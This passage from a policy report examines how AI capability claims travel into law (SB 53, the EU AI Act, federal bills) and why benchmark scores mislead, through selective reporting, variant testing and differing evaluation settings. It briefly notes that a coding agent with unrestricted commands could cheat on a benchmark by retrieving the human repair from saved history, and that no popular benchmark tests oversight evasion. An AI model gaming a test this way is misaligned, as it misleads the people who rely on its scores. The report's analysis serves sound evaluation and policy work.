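The statute's finding closest to a capability claim refers to "advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk". It cites the California Report and testimony from legislative hearings as evidence. The description of what models can do therefore became less specific as it moved from developers to the statute.

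| Document | Description of what models can do | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' system cards, February to May 2025 | Test results and risk ratings for named models | The companies' own testing |
| California Report, June 2025 | "Concerning capability jumps" | Mostly system cards and model cards |
| Committee analysis, July 2025 | o3 exceeded human experts "in certain cases" | OpenAI's announcement |
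| SB 53's findings, September 2025 | "Advances in AI model capabilities" | California Report and hearing testimony |

The committee analysis shows what legislators could read while they considered the bill, but the findings do not cite it.

At least one qualification also disappeared. Following an international review of the science, Bommasani and colleagues placed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, left out "unclear". In a statement that the July analysis reproduces, it wrote that the report had emphasised "the growing evidence" for severe harm. The final law is more careful, and its findings state only that "there is concern" that advanced models could have such capabilities.

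The case for SB 53 would probably still hold if one of the developers' results turned out to be wrong. None of the law's duties depends on a particular score, and many require companies to disclose more about their models. Weak evidence about capabilities is partly an argument for such a law. A law that restricted a model because of a single test result would be much more vulnerable to an error in that result.

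### Tracing one sentence to its source

The same Assembly committee, Privacy and Consumer Protection, held a hearing on AI risks on 27 May 2025. In the introduction to their background paper, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), committee staff told members that the latest models could "autonomously perform certain research tasks at the level of a graduate student".

None of the paper's 113 footnotes supports this sentence, and the later pages do not identify the models, the research tasks or the people who judged the work. A legislator who wanted to repeat the claim could not tell whether it came from a developer, an independent tester or a staff member's general impression.

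The sentence may have come from the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts that the Assembly staff cite many times, though this is a guess. According to the California Report's summary of that review, most experts agreed that models could solve textbook problems in mathematics and science up to graduate level but could not independently carry out long projects, such as research tasks lasting several days. If the staff were drawing on this passage, they misreported an ability to answer graduate-level questions as an ability to do graduate-level research.

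The paper's claim about o3 is easier to trace, because a footnote cites OpenAI's announcement. Staff reused much of the surrounding passage in July, though the July account of advanced models omits the sentence about graduate students. They had evidently reread the passage, because they corrected the date of GPT-4's success on the bar exam from "last year" to 2023, but they left the o3 sentence unchanged, with OpenAI still the only source for its own model's performance.

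Staff understood the danger of relying on a developer's figure. Elsewhere in the background paper, they describe a tool that Toronto used in 2022 to predict when bacteria would make it unsafe to swim at public beaches. Its developer claimed 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe.

Both figures could be true. If the water is unsafe one day in ten, a tool that misses 64% of unsafe days makes that mistake on only 6.4% of all days. It could still reach 90% accuracy overall if it gave few false alarms. Staff also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was highly accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in an outside study. The passage on o3 has no comparable warning.

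### Where benchmarks have legal effect

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Regulators can use benchmarks to judge this. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

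The European Commission can place other models in the class by applying the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to Bommasani and colleagues, these criteria include benchmarks and other capability evaluations, the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy use of training, and the number of users. Benchmarks are likely to matter most for models below the computing threshold, since the Act already presumes that models above it have high-impact capabilities.

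The American measures use computing power to decide which models they cover. S.5616, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, though each adds other conditions for some or all of its duties. For example, SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Computing power has practical advantages as a legal threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but can't run a benchmark until the model exists. A threshold based on scores would also give developers an incentive to score low. If a law imposed costly duties on every model that scored above 80% on some test, a developer could stay below the line by using a weak scaffold or allowing only one attempt, even if it used much better settings for the scores it advertised.

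The computing-power threshold has weaknesses too. Assembly staff pointed out in their July analysis that as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computing power to build a dangerous model. Regulators also depend largely on developers' records to know how much computing power went into a model, so self-reporting remains a problem.

California came close to letting officials add capability thresholds. The July version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer, and staff suggested a new definition might take into account what models can do. The enacted law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, so the legislature would have to pass any new threshold.

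SB 53 can give test results legal consequences. It requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it sets and assesses the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. If a developer commits in its framework to adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain result, failing to add them could break state law. However, the developer chooses the threshold and may also run the test.

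Regulators who want to use benchmarks also need them to test the abilities that matter under their rules. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules. It found no questions on abilities central to a loss of human control, such as evading oversight or self-replication. High scores on all of these benchmarks would therefore provide no direct evidence about those abilities.

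The result applies only to popular benchmarks. Researchers also run specialised experiments on whether models evade oversight, and the Assembly staff cited several of them. But these experiments often use artificial scenarios and do not produce a standard score, which makes them harder to use in a legal threshold.

Researchers at the European Commission's science service gave a broader warning in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025), which reviewed about 110 studies of problems with benchmarks, including contamination, weak construct validity and developers tuning models to the test. A regulator could reduce some of these problems by using held-out questions and fixed evaluation settings, but neither would help if the test measured the wrong ability.

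### What lawmakers demand of developers' statements

SB 53 bans developers of advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from certain causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

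The ban therefore covers only some benchmark results. A company could break the law by misreporting a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. An inflated score for repairing ordinary software would probably fall outside the ban, unless the company used it as evidence about catastrophic risk. The word "misleading" matters because a company can create a false impression with accurate numbers, for example by publishing a reassuring result and withholding an alarming one.

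The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that ran a flawed test honestly and with reasonable care would have a defence. This exemption avoids punishing developers for every mistake in a young science, but it also makes some incorrect statements legal.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new advanced model, which they can do in a system card. The law does not require them to report every benchmark score or the evaluation settings used.

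The FRONTIER Act contains its own ban, which is narrower than California's in some ways. It applies only to the transparency report that a developer must publish with a new model, whereas SB 53's wording could also cover a blog post or testimony. It also requires the developer to have acted knowingly. It is broader in other ways, because it covers every subject that the report must address, including the model's intended uses, and doesn't require the error to be material. It has a similar exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

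Both federal proposals would go further than SB 53 on outside checking by creating independent verification organizations, which the government would license to assess AI developers.

Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI would license these organisations and receive their audits. The auditors would examine developers with more than $500 million in revenue, checking whether each company followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was adequate. The FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary of commerce do the licensing. Its verifiers would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Smaller developers that met lower thresholds would need an annual compliance audit.

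The FRONTIER Act would also require applicants for a verifier's licence to name the benchmarks and methods they planned to use and explain how they would keep them up to date. The government could revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. Verifiers would have access to unredacted company records. They would report at least every six months and would have to disclose any important limits on what they could see.

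These arrangements would fix some of the problems with METR's study of Anthropic. The company could still remove trade secrets from the public version of an assessment, but federal officials could demand the full report and the material behind it. Anthropic, by contrast, was free to refuse the UK parliamentary committee's request. The under secretary could also order an additional assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which could include repeating a verifier's tests.

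The verification organisations would mainly judge whether a company manages catastrophic risk adequately. They could do that without rerunning its coding or science benchmarks, so a verified company's system card could still contain scores that no outsider had confirmed. A developer would also hire its own verifier, which could give the verifier a reason to please its client. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this with conflict-of-interest rules and annual reviews of the market by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

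The Great American AI Act draft would also fund new benchmarks by requiring NIST to hold at least one prize competition for reproducible tests of how well AI can automate or assist with particular jobs. The Department of Labor would then report on how it planned to use such benchmarks, along with other data and forecasts, when choosing who receives grants. Test results could therefore affect public spending without appearing in the text of a law.

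Either federal proposal could weaken California's rules. For three years, the draft would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing test results, methods and benchmarks related to catastrophic risk. A court might decide that the Act displaces SB 53's ban on misleading statements and leaves only the federal ban, which covers only knowing misstatements in transparency reports. California could argue that its obligations are not new, because SB 53 was already law.

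## How do developers choose which results to publish?

A developer can mislead readers about its model even if every score it publishes is accurate, because it also decides what to leave out. Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and omitting others that the developer obtained or could have obtained. It can happen when a company picks benchmarks for an announcement, tests several variants of a model before naming one as the product, or decides which risks to measure and disclose.

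### Which benchmarks go in the announcement

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) is a study of which benchmarks companies put forward when they release AI models. The researchers collected the main announcements for 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Chinese companies, and recorded every benchmark by hand. They found at least one benchmark for 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks in all.

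Developers rarely chose the same benchmarks. Of the benchmarks they used, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Someone who compares two new models from their announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

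Companies also choose how to describe a test. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from the developer whose model was being tested, including 10 from OpenAI. A company may build its own test because nobody else has one for a new ability, but it then controls both the test and whether the result is published.

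Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at system cards, which often include more scores. They also could not see results that companies withheld. Their study shows how much developers' choices of results differ, but not how often developers withhold bad results.

### How easily can a company find tests it wins?

Suppose two equally able models take 12 independent tests, and each has an even chance of leading on each test. There are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. A given model wins no tests in 1 of them, one test in 12, two in 66 and three in 220. So:

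chance of at least four wins = 1 − (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096 = 0.927

About 93% of the time, then, its developer could publish a chart of four tests with its model ahead on all four. About 85% of the time, both developers could publish such a chart, each using different tests. If a developer had to name its four tests before seeing any results, its chance of leading on all four would be one in 16, or about 6%.

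Real tests are not independent, because a model that is strong in mathematics tends to lead on several mathematics tests. If all 12 tests always had the same winner, the 93% would fall to 50%. But companies can choose from far more than 12 tests.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a collection of datasets for classifying measurements taken over time, shows how choosing datasets can make even a worthless idea look good. The archive's maintainers invented a method that deleted the first quarter of every series and then applied a standard technique to the rest. It beat the standard technique alone on all 20 datasets they chose to report, although the full archive confirmed that deleting the data was a bad idea. They pointed out that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether researchers picked their datasets before or after seeing the results.

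A long list of results can still be misleading. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that the choice of datasets could significantly distort how good a forecasting model looked, even as the number of reported datasets grew.

### Good reasons to leave a test out

Companies also drop tests for reasons other than hiding weakness. One is saturation, when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. If two models score 97% and 98% on 500 tasks, the gap is five tasks, and a few errors in the answer key could account for it. A developer may also stop using a contaminated test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

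Cost is another reason. Eriksson and colleagues, the European Commission researchers, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Researchers often save time by running only some of the available tests, but according to *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), they rarely check whether the smaller set ranks models in the same order as the full one. The paper tested a fixed rule that repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen. For one type of task, the rule often preserved the ranking better than random choice. A company that wants to save money could therefore use such a rule instead of picking tests by hand.

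Customers' interests also influence which results developers publish. A company that sells a coding assistant has a reason to lead with software tests. Baack and colleagues found that during 2025 developers' announcements shifted from tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge towards tests of AI agents, which plan and use tools. That shift could reflect what developers were building and selling as much as where their scores looked best.

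Published results can give readers a distorted picture even when these reasons are sincere. A company that can afford only ten tests may still choose the ten on which it expects to do well. Companies also do not reliably drop tests with known faults. Researchers reported faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025, but more than 60% of the test's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

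### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. On this public leaderboard, people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Meta disclosed this in the same sentence as the score, but placed the score among its claims for the model it was releasing.

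The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. When LMArena tested the downloadable version a week later, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores. But the experimental version gave longer answers than the downloadable one, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and it dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style.

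LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, replied in an email quoted by The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven performance users reported to services that had not yet set up the new models properly.

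Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*. He said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was a senior insider, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. The LMArena case doesn't depend on his account, because Meta's announcement shows that the score belonged to another version. His broader claim about several benchmarks has much less support.

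Meta reported that an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417. A policy analyst who shortened this to "Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417" would have made a false statement. The analyst would need to keep the words "experimental chat version" and find out whether the public could use that version.

### Testing many variants and naming one

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested many more versions. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, or 43 including LMArena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. LMArena did not require developers to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

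Eight of *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses Cohere's participation. The team could not see the private variants' scores, so it could not establish whether Meta had picked its highest scorer. The abstract of the conference version no longer names Meta but still describes one developer that tested 27 variants before publishing a model that ranked second.

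Testing many variants can inflate a score even when none is better than the others. Suppose a company tests ten variants on 500 tasks, and each would score 75% in the long run. As explained earlier, luck in the choice of tasks gives each score a standard error of 1.94 percentage points. On average, the highest of ten independent scores lies 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

expected excess = 1.54 × 1.94 = 3.0 points

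The company would typically publish a score of about 78% for a model that deserves 75%.

| Equally able variants tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 76.1% |
| 5 | 77.3% |
| 10 | 78.0% |
| 27 | 78.9% |

These figures unrealistically assume that each variant's luck is independent. Variants of one model share most of their training and take the same 500 tasks, so they tend to fail on the same ones. If the tasks suit the whole family, all ten scores rise together and the company gains nothing extra by picking the highest. When the correlation between any two variants' errors is *r*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from 3.0 points to 1.5.

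Singh and colleagues tried the strategy on the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between.

### What the leaderboard's operators dispute

LMArena contested much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical entries would differ by roughly 12 points on average by chance, and a developer that could discard one would keep the higher score.

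The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but reported its results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the results depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated in its own analysis that a developer testing 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

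The leaderboard's scale makes these figures easier to compare. Ignoring ties, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of the votes between them:

share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes, and a 100-point lead to 64%. The 11-point lead is barely noticeable, though it could move a model up several places where scores are close.

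The disagreement arises partly because the two sides measure different things. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, some variants can be better than others, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model. LMArena's figure of 11 points appears to measure only luck. LMArena considers the search for a better model legitimate, and argues that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". This is a fair defence when the developer releases the winning variant, but it doesn't cover Llama 4, because the public got a different variant.

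Luck also affects an LMArena score less over time, because people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes move the score towards its true value. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. A fixed benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified doesn't collect new data this way. If a developer picks the variant that was luckiest on its 500 tasks, running the same tasks again will reproduce much of the luck.

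The two sides also disagree about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues argued that LMArena favoured a few large developers and found no private variants from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Both accounts could be accurate if smaller groups were entitled to private tests but didn't know to ask for them.

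In an earlier reply, LMArena stressed that it published scores only for models that developers released. Willison objected that this missed the main problem, since developers could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored best. Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants each developer could test at once, to three, for example. Publishing all the scores would let readers judge how much luck might have raised the best one.

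### Risks that companies do not measure or report

A company can also leave out a whole subject. Baack and colleagues found that none of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements measured bias, harm or safety. Companies usually put results on these subjects in system cards, which fewer people read and which also have gaps.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. It scored their coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a detailed evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

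The size of that gap is partly due to how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers and leaderboards that evaluated these subjects, so those sources were unlikely to score zero. They included developers' reports because these accompanied models, and a report scored zero on every subject it left out. The developers' low scores are still informative on their own, since only 8% of their reports mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation.

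The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Meta evaluated bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely in its most recent release. The trend on bias across all developers is less clear, because the average score recovered in the last quarter studied, though that quarter included only 11 models.

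Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 10 people from organisations that develop models about the reasons for the gaps. Some said they lacked staff or good evaluation methods, especially for privacy and labour. Others described leaving results out by choice. One said companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad", and another said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The second person also said companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but they do show that some omissions are deliberate.

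Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they need the company's records to work out how much energy training used or how much the company paid its data workers. If a system card gives no figure for something, a policymaker cannot tell whether the company never measured it, measured it and withheld the result, or had no reliable way to measure it.

### Committing to the tests in advance

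A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing its list of tests before it has any results, and then reporting every score. Researchers call this preregistration. In the example of two equally able models, the developer would have to publish all 12 results instead of picking out four wins, and readers would usually see a fairly even split.

The same approach works for variants. A company could use one set of tasks to choose among ten variants, then test the winner once on a second, independently chosen set and publish only that second score. The winner's luck on the first set would not carry over, so if the ten variants were equally able, the published score would average 75% instead of 78%. The company would still benefit from any real improvement it had found.

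For risks, a developer would commit in advance to the subjects it will cover and to what would count as a bad result. Otherwise, it could see a worrying score and then raise its threshold for danger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators fix the categories of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, gives full credit on one criterion only if a developer states whether it registered its interpretation of possible results beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

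Preregistration is uncommon in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the field's publishing venues do not require it and argues that they should, partly so that policymakers can judge how reliable a finding is. The paper acknowledges that preregistration can lengthen projects and add stress. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a protocol that Carro and colleagues drafted for preregistering AI evaluations.

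Some researchers have already preregistered tests of commercial models. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a team first tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 it registered its full method and the rules for which future models would qualify. It then tested six models that those companies released later, and treated the first, Grok 4.20, as the main test of its predictions. The team could not have chosen its method to suit Grok 4.20's results, because the model was not available when the team registered the method.

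Unlike this team, developers can test their own unreleased models in private, which gives them an opportunity to cheat. A company could run 50 benchmarks, register the 12 with the best scores and then claim it had committed to them in advance. To prevent this, it would have to publish its list of benchmarks before the model was ready to test, or let an outside body run held-out tests. The list would also need a rule for replacing saturated or contaminated tests. For example, a developer could promise to publish a final score on any test it retires, and to choose the replacement before running any of its models on the new test.

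## Why can two scores for the same model differ?

Even a developer that published every result would have to choose its evaluation settings, which can change a score by several points. Claude Mythos Preview has two published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 93.9% in the model's system card, a figure Meserole gave to Congress as 93%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report mainly about a Chinese model, lists a score of 89.6% for Mythos. The difference of 4.3 percentage points, or about 21 of the 500 tasks, can arise without either tester making a mistake.

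### How much of the Mythos gap is chance?

| Setting | Anthropic | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 500 | 489 |
| Runs | Average of five | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Not stated for Mythos |
| Scaffold | Not named in its entry for this test | A general-purpose agent from Inspect, a public testing toolkit |
| Text limit | Context of up to 1 million tokens | Budget of 500,000 weighted tokens |

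Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

The 11 tasks that CAISI left out explain almost none of the difference between the two scores. A score of 93.9% on 500 tasks means that Mythos solved about 469.5 of them in an average run. If it solved all 11 of the omitted tasks, Anthropic's score on the other 489 would be 458.5 / 489 = 93.8%. If it failed all 11, the score would be 96.0%. Using CAISI's tasks would lower Anthropic's score by about 0.1 percentage points at most, and might raise it.

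Chance could explain more. CAISI gives its result as 89.6 ± 1.4, and the formula for the standard error produces the same 1.4 points for that score on 489 tasks. Anthropic's standard error is about 1.1 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(1.38² + 1.07²) = 1.75 points

The 95% margin would then be 3.4 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 4.3 points. A reader who started from Meserole's 93% would see a gap of only 3.4 points and could reasonably attribute all of it to chance.

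But the two testers used nearly the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions mostly cancels out. Luck between runs remains, because a model may repair a fault on one try and miss it on the next. This contributes at most 1.38 points to the standard error of CAISI's score and 1.07 / √5 = 0.48 points to that of Anthropic's five-run average. Together these give a margin of 2.9 points. The true margin is probably smaller, since the calculation assumes that every task is equally uncertain, whereas a strong model solves most tasks every time.

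At least a third of the gap, and probably more, therefore comes from differences in how the two bodies ran the test. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences", but does not estimate how much each contributes. Contamination is unlikely to explain the gap, because both testers gave the same model the same public tasks.

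Other results fit CAISI's account. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 79% on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic reported 80.8%. On GPQA Diamond, which needs no scaffold, Mythos scored 92.9% in CAISI's test and 94.5% in Anthropic's, a difference smaller than CAISI's standard error.

### The prompt

A prompt written for a particular model or test usually raises the score. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt recommended by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt contains instructions to give an explanation, then a short final answer, then the model's confidence in that answer, but no help with the mathematics. CAISI doesn't explain the effect, but the prompt most likely helped the scoring program find the answer more reliably.

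The prompt's effect is larger than the differences between the models. On each of CAISI's three mathematics tests, the five models in its main table scored within four points of one another. An analyst who tested one model with a helpful prompt and another without it could easily reverse their ranking.

Prompt wording matters less on other tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and different amounts of randomness in its answers. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant.

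A prompt can also include information about how the test works. Epoch AI says on its SWE-bench page that it tells models not to modify the project's tests, because the original tests determine whether the repair is correct. Without that instruction, a model might rename part of the program, update the tests to match, and fail the original tests even though its repair was sound.

### The scaffold

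For agents, the scaffold often matters more than the prompt. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A model usually scores higher with a scaffold built for it, partly because developers train models to work with particular tools.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that is separate from the government's CAISI, measured this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It ran OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, in a plain scaffold that only lets a model type commands, and again in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

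| Model | CAIS, plain scaffold | CAIS, Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | Not run | 53.4% |

Codex added about four points to the largest OpenAI model's score and 12 to 15 points to the scores of the two smaller models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in the plain scaffold than Anthropic had reported, so an outsider's simpler set-up doesn't always produce a lower score. Even when both used Codex, CAIS's scores were 0.3 to 3.7 points lower than OpenAI's.

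A scaffold can also let a model cheat. CAIS found that an agent with unrestricted commands could look up the human repair in the project's saved history or on the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked the websites before it ran its tests. A tester who did not take these steps could get a higher score from the same model, even if the model programmed no better.

### Effort, time and token budgets

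The gain from extra reasoning effort can be small. OpenAI reported 76.5% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at "high" effort and 77.9% at the next level up, as Willison noted.

Time limits can matter much more. Anthropic tested Mythos on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and reported 82%. It then raised the time limit to four hours, roughly four times the standard, and used a corrected version of the tasks, and the score rose to 92.1%. Anthropic made both changes at once, so the result does not show how much the extra time contributed. It argued that the standard limits penalise slow models, which is a fair objection if the aim is to measure skill, but a customer who needs an answer within an hour may also care about speed.

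A token budget limits how much the model can read and write. CAISI counts output tokens in full, then adds 23% of the distinct input tokens and 2% of all input tokens, including repeats. An agent that rereads a 100,000-token conversation 50 times would use 50 × 100,000 × 0.02 = 100,000 weighted tokens, a fifth of CAISI's budget for SWE-bench Verified, in addition to the tokens counted for its output and distinct input. The limit doesn't affect quick repairs but can end a long attempt before the model finishes. It therefore tends to lower scores on the hardest tasks, which are most of the tasks left unsolved by a model that already solves nine in ten.

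### Several attempts, combined in different ways

Testers often run a model several times. Averaging the results makes the score more stable but does not tend to raise or lower it. Other ways of combining the attempts usually raise the score.

Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks every time and never solves another 20%. It solves the remaining 10% on half of its attempts. Its average score is 75%. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the score becomes:

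70 + 10 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 79.7%

In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and the tester scores only its most common answer. This raises the score when the wrong answers vary, because the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, but lowers it when the model keeps making the same mistake. On a true-or-false question, a model that is right 60% of the time would be right 68% of the time after a vote over five answers, while one that is right 40% of the time would fall to 32%.

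*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post whose writer also wrote OpenAI's article on the problems with SWE-bench Verified, describes how OpenAI changed this setting on AIME, a mathematics competition. The company took a majority vote of 64 answers for o1 and of eight for o3. By GPT-5, it seemed to have dropped voting but let the model use tools. A trend plotted from the three scores would therefore reflect changes in the rules as well as better models.

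A company can also try two settings and report the better result. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* states that the company shows the highest score achieved with or without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic used the mode for some tests but not for SWE-bench Verified. It disclosed each choice, but picking the higher of two scores still favours the luckier one, as testing several variants does.

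### Which tasks count, and what counts as solved

Leaving tasks out raises a score if the model would have failed them. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Epoch AI attributes the omission to problems running the other 23. A score of 75% on 477 tasks means the model solved about 358. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve. If it would do about as well on those as on the others, the omission makes little difference.

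The scoring rule can raise or lower a model's score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working repairs, which lowers scores, while others have tests that check too little and accept incomplete repairs, which raises scores.

CAISI's description of its scoring on SWE-bench Verified is slightly ambiguous. In May it described the percentage of tasks solved, but in July it said it reports the percentage of test cases passed, which could mean that partly successful repairs earn credit. Partial credit would raise a score, so it could not explain why CAISI's result for Mythos was lower than Anthropic's. CAISI's standard error also matches scoring that gives no partial credit.

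Some tests need a judge instead of an answer key. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs, Anthropic used three AI models as judges and kept the lowest of their scores. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 42.3%, while MathArena, the outside group whose method it followed, gave the same model 47.0%. Two of Anthropic's judges were its own models, which might favour Claude, but taking the lowest score limits the effect of any one generous judge.

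Other tests use an AI model to play a customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. It also cites a review which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one airline-booking test.

### Safeguards and the route to the model

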